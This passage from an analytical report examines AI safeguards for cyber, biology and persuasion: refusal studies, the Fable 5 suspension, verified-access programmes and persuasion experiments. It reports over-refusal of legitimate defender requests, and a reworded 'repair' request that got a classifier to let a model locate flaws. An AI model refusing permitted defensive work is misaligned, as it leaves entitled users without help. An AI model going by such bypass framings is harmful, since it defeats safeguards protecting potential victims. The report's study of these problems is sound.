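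Their scheme also distinguishes writing an exploit from launching an attack, which Anthropic's classes do not. The distinction makes no difference to a developer that blocks both, but it would help one that wants to let verified testers use its model to write exploits but not to launch attacks.

The scheme is hard to apply because a developer would need a system that assigns the ratings automatically, and even experts disagree about some of them. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective and think data on real requests should replace them. They also admit that rating one request at a time misses attackers who divide a job into small pieces, as happened in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

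### How often models refused student defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help cyber defenders. The team worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models. They analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. The models refused 291 of the 2,390 requests (12.2%).

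Among three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6%. Refusal rates varied even more by task than by model.

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (tightening a system's settings against attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

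These rates are probably too high. The team counted refusals with a program that searches for typical phrases, such as apologies and warnings about misuse. It also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, compared with the program's 50%. It is unsafe to use these figures to correct the overall rate, because the program flagged answers in this sample four times as often as in the full set. That would be very unlikely if the sample were random, as the paper describes it.

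Treating every refusal as an error is also debatable. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train people for a competition. Anthropic's current rules would class that as high-risk. The student was honest, but the request alone gave good reason for caution.

Telling the model about the competition didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or a defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers use them in jailbreaks. When a language model rewrote the requests to leave the claims out, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is fairly good evidence that the claims increased refusals, although the rewriting also changed other wording. In the password example, training "our cyber athletes" became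 enhancing "our skills".

Teaching models to believe users' claims of permission is not much of a solution, because those models would be easy to fool. Campbell and colleagues want systems to be able to check permission, which leads to verified access.

### Attack words and similar meanings

In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post about the study, Campbell (2026) attributes the refusals mainly to vocabulary. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. Campbell concludes that models rely heavily on surface-level cues.

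The paper complicates this explanation. The team trained simple programs to predict which requests the models had refused. Each program's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A program that used only the presence of attack words or claims of permission scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, scored 0.827.

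Both findings can be true because the attack words were rare. If s is the share of requests that contained one, the published rates give

- 30.5% × s + 11.2% × (1 − s) = 12.2%

so s is about 5%, or roughly 120 requests. They account for about 37 of the 291 refusals. An attack word made a refusal much more likely, but around seven in eight refusals involved none of the words on the list. A developer who stopped a model from reacting to those words would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

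Campbell and colleagues think the words push a request closer in meaning to the harmful examples that models were trained to refuse. This explanation fits the results, but embeddings also reflect the task and how dangerous it is. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether the models misclassified harmless requests as dangerous or correctly identified tasks that would help an attacker.

The study's highest refusal rate was 50%, for requests with both an attack word and a claim of permission. The published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests, so a few different answers would have changed the figure considerably. The post describes the overall 12.2% as outright refusals and says that adding vague answers would raise it, but in the paper the 12.2% already includes them.

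Most of the newer evidence comes from individual cases. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes one from July 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked a commercial model to help investigate, but it refused, and they lost time switching to an open-weight model. Bianco, who writes for the security company Cisco Talos, points out that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly.

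KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which a developer was checking his own project with Claude. Claude found one flaw, which took a single line to fix, before the cyber safeguards stopped the work, and he finished with an open-weight model. Anthropic's usage policy permits security research on users' own systems, but the classifier had no proof of ownership. These cases show that the problem continued after the 2024 models, but not how common it is, and nobody appears to have repeated the competition study on current models.

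### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5 was withdrawn three days later because of a disagreement about one defensive request.

Researchers at Amazon gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps. This account comes from Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the company's chief executive, Katie Moussouris. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was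 not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Defenders need a model that can fix a flaw, explain the fix and write a test for it, and in her view no developer could block these tasks without making the model worse at defence. However, Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model had to find the flaws before it could fix them, so an attacker could use the same method to locate weaknesses.

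*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive raised the finding with senior US officials on 11 June. Accounts of what followed differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused. A source close to the company told Fortune, Nolan's magazine, that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

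On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Anthropic objected that the same standard would "essentially halt" new releases by every leading developer, in a statement quoted by Ma (2026) in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*.

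Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. In its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. About 100 security professionals also said in an open letter that other models could perform similar reviews. According to Moussouris, however, the signatories hadn't read Amazon's report.

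If Anthropic's tests are right, the examples in the report gave attackers little or no extra help. But those examples don't show what the method could have done with harder code. The Amazon researchers used known and planted flaws, which weaker models might be expected to find. If the classifier missed a search for flaws when the user called it a repair, the same wording might also have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the method exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models, but an outside test on difficult, unpublished flaws would be better evidence. A government official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because they were less capable.

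Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that method, so it doesn't show how often a different rewording would succeed. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

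The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that defenders do such work every day. Blocked requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8, and she expected that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. Attackers could meanwhile use foreign or open-weight models without these restrictions. Her company sells help with managing software flaws, but Anthropic itself acknowledged the increase in false positives.

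The decision is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own rules. The company described the reported behaviour as routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, which would place it in the low-risk or even the benign class, probably with a severity score at or near 0. Anthropic blocked it anyway while the model was under government export controls, knowing that the block would also hinder legitimate users. Evidently, factors other than competitors' capabilities also affect where the company sets the boundary.

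Anthropic has since loosened its restrictions somewhat. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards, according to Kelly on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. In October it told users that they could use its general models to look for flaws in source code they own, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Without verification, though, a model still has to rely on the user's claim to own the code.

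### OpenAI's refusal test for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got an answer therefore fell to about a fifth of its previous level. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training of the model itself. Separate classifiers and later monitoring of accounts may still catch an attacker who gets past the model's own refusals.

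OpenAI's 91.5% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 99%, because OpenAI measured refusals across a set of jailbreak tests, while Anthropic measured how often a classifier blocked one known method. Neither figure is the share of all malicious requests that a safeguard stops in practice.

OpenAI judges that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. One successful jailbreak of Astra could therefore do more damage than several of GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower jailbreak success rate reduces the risk only if it outweighs this increase in harm, and we can't tell whether it does from refusal rates.

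They also don't measure how the safeguards affect defenders, since a model that refused every question about security would score 100% on a set of jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones. That claim covers difficult requests in general, and the overview gives no separate rate for cyber security. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause defenders more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. It also applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers high-risk.

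Running the student competition's requests through both OpenAI models would help to show whether Astra's gain against jailbreaks makes it less useful to defenders. If Astra answered as many of the requests as GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain would have had little effect on this group of defenders. If it answered far fewer, some of the gain would simply come from refusing more requests. Researchers would need to label the answers by hand this time and add a few harder tasks, because students defending a practice network rarely need the capabilities that make Astra dangerous.

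## Restricting capabilities to verified users

Verifying users can give AI developers some of the evidence that a conversation leaves out, such as who employs a security tester or whether a virologist has a biosafety certificate. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced verified-access programmes for security work in 2026, and both have smaller ones for the life sciences.

A passport shows a user's name and a certificate shows their training, but neither shows that the user has permission for a particular task, such as attacking a hospital's booking system this week with the hospital's agreement.

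### How credentials unlock categories

In the framework Wybitul proposed in 2025, a developer and outside experts divide sensitive content into categories by subject and risk, then decide which credential a user needs to access each one. For a dangerous pathogen, the experts would split the work into parts, such as obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and running the equipment, and judge how often each part serves harmless and harmful ends. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that this is sometimes possible, because its schedules list precursors as well as the weapons themselves.

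A user might ask a model which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. As the model writes its answer, a classifier assigns the text to a high-risk category, and the system checks the user's account. An immunologist with a biosafety certificate on file gets the answer. A student who has shown only a passport gets a refusal that names the missing certificate. If the classification is uncertain, the system can let the model finish, log the exchange and hold the answer for review. An attacker who splits a forbidden question into ordinary-looking parts still needs the credential for every part that falls into a restricted category, so clever wording helps much less.

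Verification also makes the classifier's task easier, because it only has to recognise whether a request is about virology, rather than whether the virologist is honest. Biologists would have had much less to complain about at Fable 5's launch if a quick check had given them access.

Wybitul considers several ways to sort the answers. Training a separate model for each set of credentials would be very secure but could require dozens of models. Removable modules, like those in GRAM, might do this within one model, and an attacker who disabled a module to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge stored in it. An ordinary classifier is the most practical choice, though it is often less capable than the model it monitors. He tested none of them for this purpose. Anthropic's paired releases come closest to the classifier option, since its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos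 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards.

Wybitul argues that access control can help legitimate users without hurting any of them if the developer applies it only to requests it already refuses, because users can verify themselves or ignore the offer. The effect on safety depends on who passes verification. In the earlier invented example, a classifier blocked about 20,000 legitimate requests that resembled attacks and nine or ten harmful ones. Suppose verified users send half of those legitimate requests and one of the harmful ones. Exempting these users would allow about 10,000 more legitimate requests and about one more harmful one. This is worthwhile unless the average misuse does more than roughly 10,000 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. Much security work would pass this test, but a request that might help start a pandemic could fail it, which is a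 reason to vet biologists more strictly.

Stricter verification costs more and takes longer. Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check costs under $2 per user, paid once, and thinks it helps mainly by deterring misuse and leaving a trail for investigators. Professional certificates provide more information about a person, but fewer people have them.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, together with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Trusted users would face fewer restrictions, and research teams that needed more access could ask to join an invite-only programme. Members still could not use the models to steal data, make malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI expanded the programme in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, and now runs trusted access in two tiers under the name Daybreak.

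Daybreak Blue is open to adults, companies and governments that do defensive work, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, security skills and planned work, and it also considers how much they could strengthen security more widely. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and individuals can't apply for it. Approval for either tier reduces refusals but doesn't remove every safeguard. Members have to turn on the looser setting and must not share their access with their own customers. They are not exempt from data retention. OpenAI's help page doesn't list the number of members in either tier.

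OpenAI restricts access more tightly for GPT-6 Astra, which it considers exceptionally dangerous, than for less capable models. In September it said that a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber capabilities first and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. Under the current rules, Blue members get reduced refusals on Astra only if they work in an organisation that also has Red approval. An independent researcher with Blue access therefore gets the same Astra as an unverified user, though Blue does loosen the safeguards on less capable models such as GPT-6 Sol. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires Red and a further approval.

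OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a narrower program for biology, open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use before admitting them. Their researchers get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. The page doesn't include the number of institutions that have joined or the standard they must meet.

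### Anthropic's programmes

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reports that another 150 organisations from more than fifteen countries later joined, in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare. Citing the Financial Times, it also reports that NATO and the European cyber security agency ENISA got access.

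At the time of that expansion, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* conceded that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Yet Anthropic released a model of this class, Fable 5, to the public soon afterwards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this was less than three months after the first restricted release. Defenders whose work Fable 5 blocked still needed another way to do it.

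Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offered verified users a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Added work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
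| Main evidence | Photo ID or business registration, description of the work | Professional accreditation or proof of an established security team | Authority to test such systems, and tasks that Red Team Access still blocks |
| User limit | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage or several other kinds of attack. The two higher tiers also require an organisation to attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use. The US government takes part in every review for Specialized Access. Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for the models they already use.

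With Red Team Access, Anthropic comes closer to checking permission than a classifier can. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But the team confirms this when it applies, and the published rules don't require it to show Anthropic the approval for any particular test. The check therefore doesn't stop a member from attacking a system without permission, though it gives Anthropic a name and a record if that happens.

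Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people must be able to review automated warnings. The standard retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in their own cloud storage, where the customer would by default do any human review. That arrangement could catch misuse by an employee, but it would be much less useful if the company itself were dishonest.

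Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. In September, Anthropic said that it and the US government had enrolled the first participants, and that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Participants get safeguards designed for professional research and drug development, but restrictions in other fields still apply. Likewise, approval for cyber work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards.

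Researchers can now apply for the newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. On the company's test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A biologist who uses Opus 5.5 instead of Mythos therefore loses little on this kind of task, unless its safeguards stop it from answering.

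### Who can be vouched for, and what one defector could do

Virology is a small profession, and most virologists work in institutions that already keep records on them. A university or company can confirm that someone works in its laboratory, a biosafety committee can confirm that it has approved a project, and some governments certify people or facilities to handle dangerous pathogens. A developer can therefore ask users for evidence that one of these bodies has already checked. Computational biologists are harder to check, because a person who designs proteins on a laptop may never have needed a biosafety certificate.

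No single body licenses all security professionals. In place of a licence, Anthropic accepts several kinds of partial evidence from testing firms, such as accreditation by the industry body CREST or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can instead show a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work for a client. These records are evidence that people are competent and have a reputation to lose. A criminal can also have both, but risks that reputation by misusing the access.

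The damage one dishonest verified user could do also differs between cyber security and biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that an AI system can find a flaw, write the exploit and act on a computer directly, whereas a biological attacker still has to acquire materials and complete the laboratory work. A developer or the police may therefore have longer to notice a verified biologist who is misusing their access, but the worst outcome in biology is much worse.

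The size of a programme matters as well. If N people have access and each has a yearly probability p of misusing it or losing control of an account, then

- Expected incidents per year = N × p

If all of the roughly 200 Glasswing partners filled 25 places each, the limit for Specialized Access, 5,000 people would have access. If each person's access had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leading to an incident (an invented figure), there would be an average of five incidents a year. In cyber security, the benefit to defenders might justify five intrusions of ordinary severity. A biology programme of the same size and reliability would be hard to justify if even one of the five incidents could lead to a pandemic. It would have to admit fewer people, check them better or unlock less for each.

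Persuasion has no comparable group of users to verify. Political parties, charities and advertising agencies can prove who they are, but so can the organisers of a deceptive campaign, and some deceptive campaigns come from registered organisations. A developer that reserved persuasive writing for verified users would restrict a large part of what people use language models for and learn little about who intended to deceive.

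### Researchers and small organisations left out

The tiers favour people with an employer. A self-employed tester without a registered firm can't get Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for reporting flaws, can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access. This covers confirming that a flaw is real, but developing an exploit requires the tier above. Companies sometimes want a working exploit before they accept a report, so Defense Access may cover only part of an independent researcher's job.

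Security requirements make account theft less likely, but they are easier for a large company such as a bank to meet than for a volunteer who maintains open-source software. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant logins and prohibits long-lived access keys. Red Team Access also requires company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

An applicant's country and customers can also count against it. In an earlier October version of its programme page, Anthropic said it considers the legal environment an organisation works in, including whether it could be forced to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both concerns are reasonable, but an honest tester can do nothing about being in the wrong country. Wybitul recognises a similar problem with certificates that aren't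 available everywhere, and suggests approving applicants manually until regional authorities can help.

Developers can give people a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how Claude Security uses Mythos 5 to scan a company's code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model for an exploit, and a person must approve every patch. Other security companies can build Mythos 5 into products with similar limits. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects.

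This approach removes much of the need to vet users, because a patch is usually more useful to a defender than to an attacker. But a reader can still learn from a patch where the flaw was, and a customer could submit someone else's code if the product can't confirm who owns it. A defender with an unusual problem, such as unfamiliar malware found during a break-in, also needs to ask follow-up questions that a fixed product may not allow.

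Biology has fewer such alternatives. Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* offered possible exemptions from the biology classifiers to projects that might trigger them, with applications open until August 2026. An exemption could help a small nonprofit that OpenAI's programme would exclude because it has no service agreement, but a grant competition reaches only a few researchers and closes on a fixed date.

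### Slowing defenders more than attackers

In the Help Net Security interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and security chief at the company Aisle, argues that an access restriction that both attackers and defenders could eventually get round hurts defenders more. She says defenders are short of time, staff and tools, while attackers don't have to wait for a budget or a purchasing department. She compares such restrictions to the US export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which in her view mainly delayed defenders.

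Baloo also makes the best case for restriction. Elite state hackers already have advanced skills, so the main danger is that a capable model will let many more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Access controls can slow that spread and make it harder, even if determined attackers evade them. Her test is whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers. US officials are meant to apply a similar test when they decide whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it secret.

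The comparison with encryption is imperfect because anyone could copy an encryption program, whereas a hosted model runs on its developer's servers. Attackers can't download Mythos unless someone steals its weights, so a restriction can hold until a comparable model is freely available. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that public models are at most a few months behind, which suggests that this period is short. Restriction then makes sense if defenders are admitted quickly enough to use those months. A hospital that waits three months for approval may get access at about the same time as attackers get a comparable model.

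The boundary between open and restricted capabilities has moved quickly. Anthropic published its four classes of cyber request in July, and by September it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, while still redirecting requests for exploits. A verification programme has to keep changing what it unlocks, or it will end up verifying people before giving them capabilities that everyone already has.

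### Stolen accounts and insiders

An attacker who can't pass a check may take over the account of someone who has. Anthropic's rules on logins and short-lived keys address this, and OpenAI requires organisations to use GPT-6 Cyber from approved internet addresses. Such measures matter because attackers already put effort into creating false identities. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models' capabilities often use thousands of fake accounts. Passing a photo ID and live selfie check thousands of times is much harder than opening thousands of email accounts, but someone planning a single serious attack needs to pass only once.

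Insiders do not need to steal anything, and monitoring the text of their requests runs into the problem that verification was meant to solve. Records outside the conversation could help. If a testing firm registered each contract and the systems it covered, an automated check could stop the model when it targeted a system not on the list. Anthropic asks firms for a past contract, report or client reference when they apply, but its published rules do not describe checking the targets of each job. Such a check would also require clients to let their testers share sensitive details with an AI company.

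Wybitul also raises a privacy concern. Once a developer links real names to questions about pathogens or software flaws, its records become valuable to spies and thieves. Some honest researchers may avoid the programme for that reason.

### What the outcome data leave out

In the best-known result, Project Glasswing partners had already found more than 10,000 high or critical security flaws with Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). This is good evidence that a small verified group can do a lot of useful work, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners fixed or how many they would have found with other tools. The partners were also large organisations that Anthropic selected, so the result is weak evidence of what a two-person testing firm would achieve.

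Less data is available on the other programmes. Their public pages don't show how many people applied, how many the companies rejected, or how many verified users later misused their access. The only sign of a backlog is Anthropic's notice that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Without figures on applications, rejections and misuse, outsiders can't calculate how much legitimate work the checks restore or how much misuse they allow.

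Developers could test their vetting by hiring people to apply with forged documents, borrowed identities or real but irrelevant certificates, and publish the share who got in. They could also follow a sample of users whose legitimate work a classifier had blocked, and record how many applied for access, how long they waited and whether the blocks stopped. The second study would be especially useful in biology, where developers have published the least about whom they admit.

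## Persuasion through ordinary-looking text

No credential separates honest persuaders from dishonest ones, so safeguards against harmful persuasion have to rely on what a message contains or how it spreads. The content alone often doesn't show whether the persuader is honest.

### One message, two senders

Suppose measles is spreading in a city, and a model writes a short post saying that cases are rising and that vaccination is free at every clinic until Friday. The city's health agency publishes the post under its own name. A contractor publishes the same post through 400 fake accounts that pose as local parents.

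Every word is true and the advice is good in both cases, but the contractor's readers mistakenly think hundreds of neighbours have independently decided to speak up. Once readers trust these accounts, the contractor can use them to sell a fake remedy or spread a rumour before an election.

| What could make the post harmful | In this example | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | The clinics have already closed | Anyone who checks |
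| Concealed authorship | One contractor runs all the accounts | The platform, from account records |
| Targeting | One district gets a version with the wrong date | The platform, or people who compare versions |
| Scale | A few people's view looks like a whole city's | The platform, or the model's developer if one customer requests all the posts |

A refusal classifier that reads the post could detect only the falsehood, and only if it had the clinics' current opening hours. The request may be more suspicious than the post, for example if someone asks for 400 versions in the voices of invented parents rather than one announcement. But a novelist or a company testing its moderation software might also want invented voices, and the contractor can spread the requests over several accounts.

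Google DeepMind separates rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). This distinction works well for a chatbot that frightens someone into refusing treatment. It is harder to apply to an anti-smoking campaign, which may also use fear, and the contractor's post would pass as rational persuasion.

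### Models against debaters and canvassers

Safeguards would matter less if models were no more persuasive than the people a campaign could hire. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with expert humans in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders, commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, shifted opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversation did.

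| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's advantage over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The improvement from coaching was too small to distinguish from chance.

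In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

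The participants had also agreed to take part in paid research, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Outside a study, many people would ignore a stranger who wanted to discuss tax policy for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a campaign reaches can matter more than how persuasive each contact is. But an AI can talk to the same person many times, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

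### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A safeguard might be able to detect persuasion that relies on an unusual technique. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for such techniques in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They varied the models, training and instructions, and measured how much participants' opinions changed.

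| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model rates most persuasive (open models) | +2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Information about the person | +0.4 |

Personalisation made little difference, so a ban on tailoring arguments to individual voters would do little to make chatbots less persuasive. It could still prevent harms that depend on who receives a message, such as a false polling date sent to one neighbourhood. Chatbots were less persuasive when told to use storytelling or appeal to a person's moral values than when told to provide information.

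Conversation increased persuasion more than personalisation did. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The contractor's fake accounts would therefore be more persuasive replying to people than posting.

The 2026 experiments suggest that the AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it gave. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

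A developer could impose the same limits on political conversations. That would reduce persuasion, but it would also give shorter and slower answers to everyone who wanted a thorough explanation of, say, a pension reform. The misuse-use tradeoff would be poor, because most people who ask about politics are not running a campaign, and someone using the model to draft posts would hardly notice the delay.

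### Why inaccuracy is a weak signal

In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

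An automated fact-checker could look for this difference. Ratings from the one that Hackenburg and colleagues used correlated fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). The most persuasive system would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

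But the accuracy of claims differed about as much between experiments as between more and less persuasive instructions. In one experiment, 70% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate under ordinary persuasion instructions. In a later one, 72% were accurate even under the more persuasive instruction to provide information. A classifier that flagged any conversation with less than 71% accuracy would have flagged the average conversation under the ordinary instructions in the first experiment, but missed the average one under the more persuasive instruction in the second. A classifier that counted claims instead would flag long, informative answers, including good ones.

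The persuasive effect also doesn't seem to depend on the false claims. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, making more inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. A propagandist who checked the claims and removed the false ones would probably lose little persuasive effect.

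Accuracy training is worthwhile because it can reduce the false beliefs that a persuasive model spreads without requiring developers to decide who is using it honestly. In the 2025 experiments, training open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasiveness about the same. If that holds more generally, a health agency could use more accurate models without losing persuasiveness.

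Readers are unlikely to do this checking themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims in a conversation and whether people thought their partner had lied. Accuracy training would not help with the contractor's posts, which are already true, or with true stories chosen to mislead.

### Refusals and labels

A developer can tell a model to refuse deceptive political work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, refers to two related policies. One bans using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views, and the other bans using them for political campaigning or lobbying.

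The policy on campaigning avoids the hardest judgement, which is whether a campaign is honest. A classifier can recognise a campaign speech more easily. But the policy also excludes honest candidates, including those with small campaigns who can't afford a speechwriter. It would do little about the measles posts, which look like public health information.

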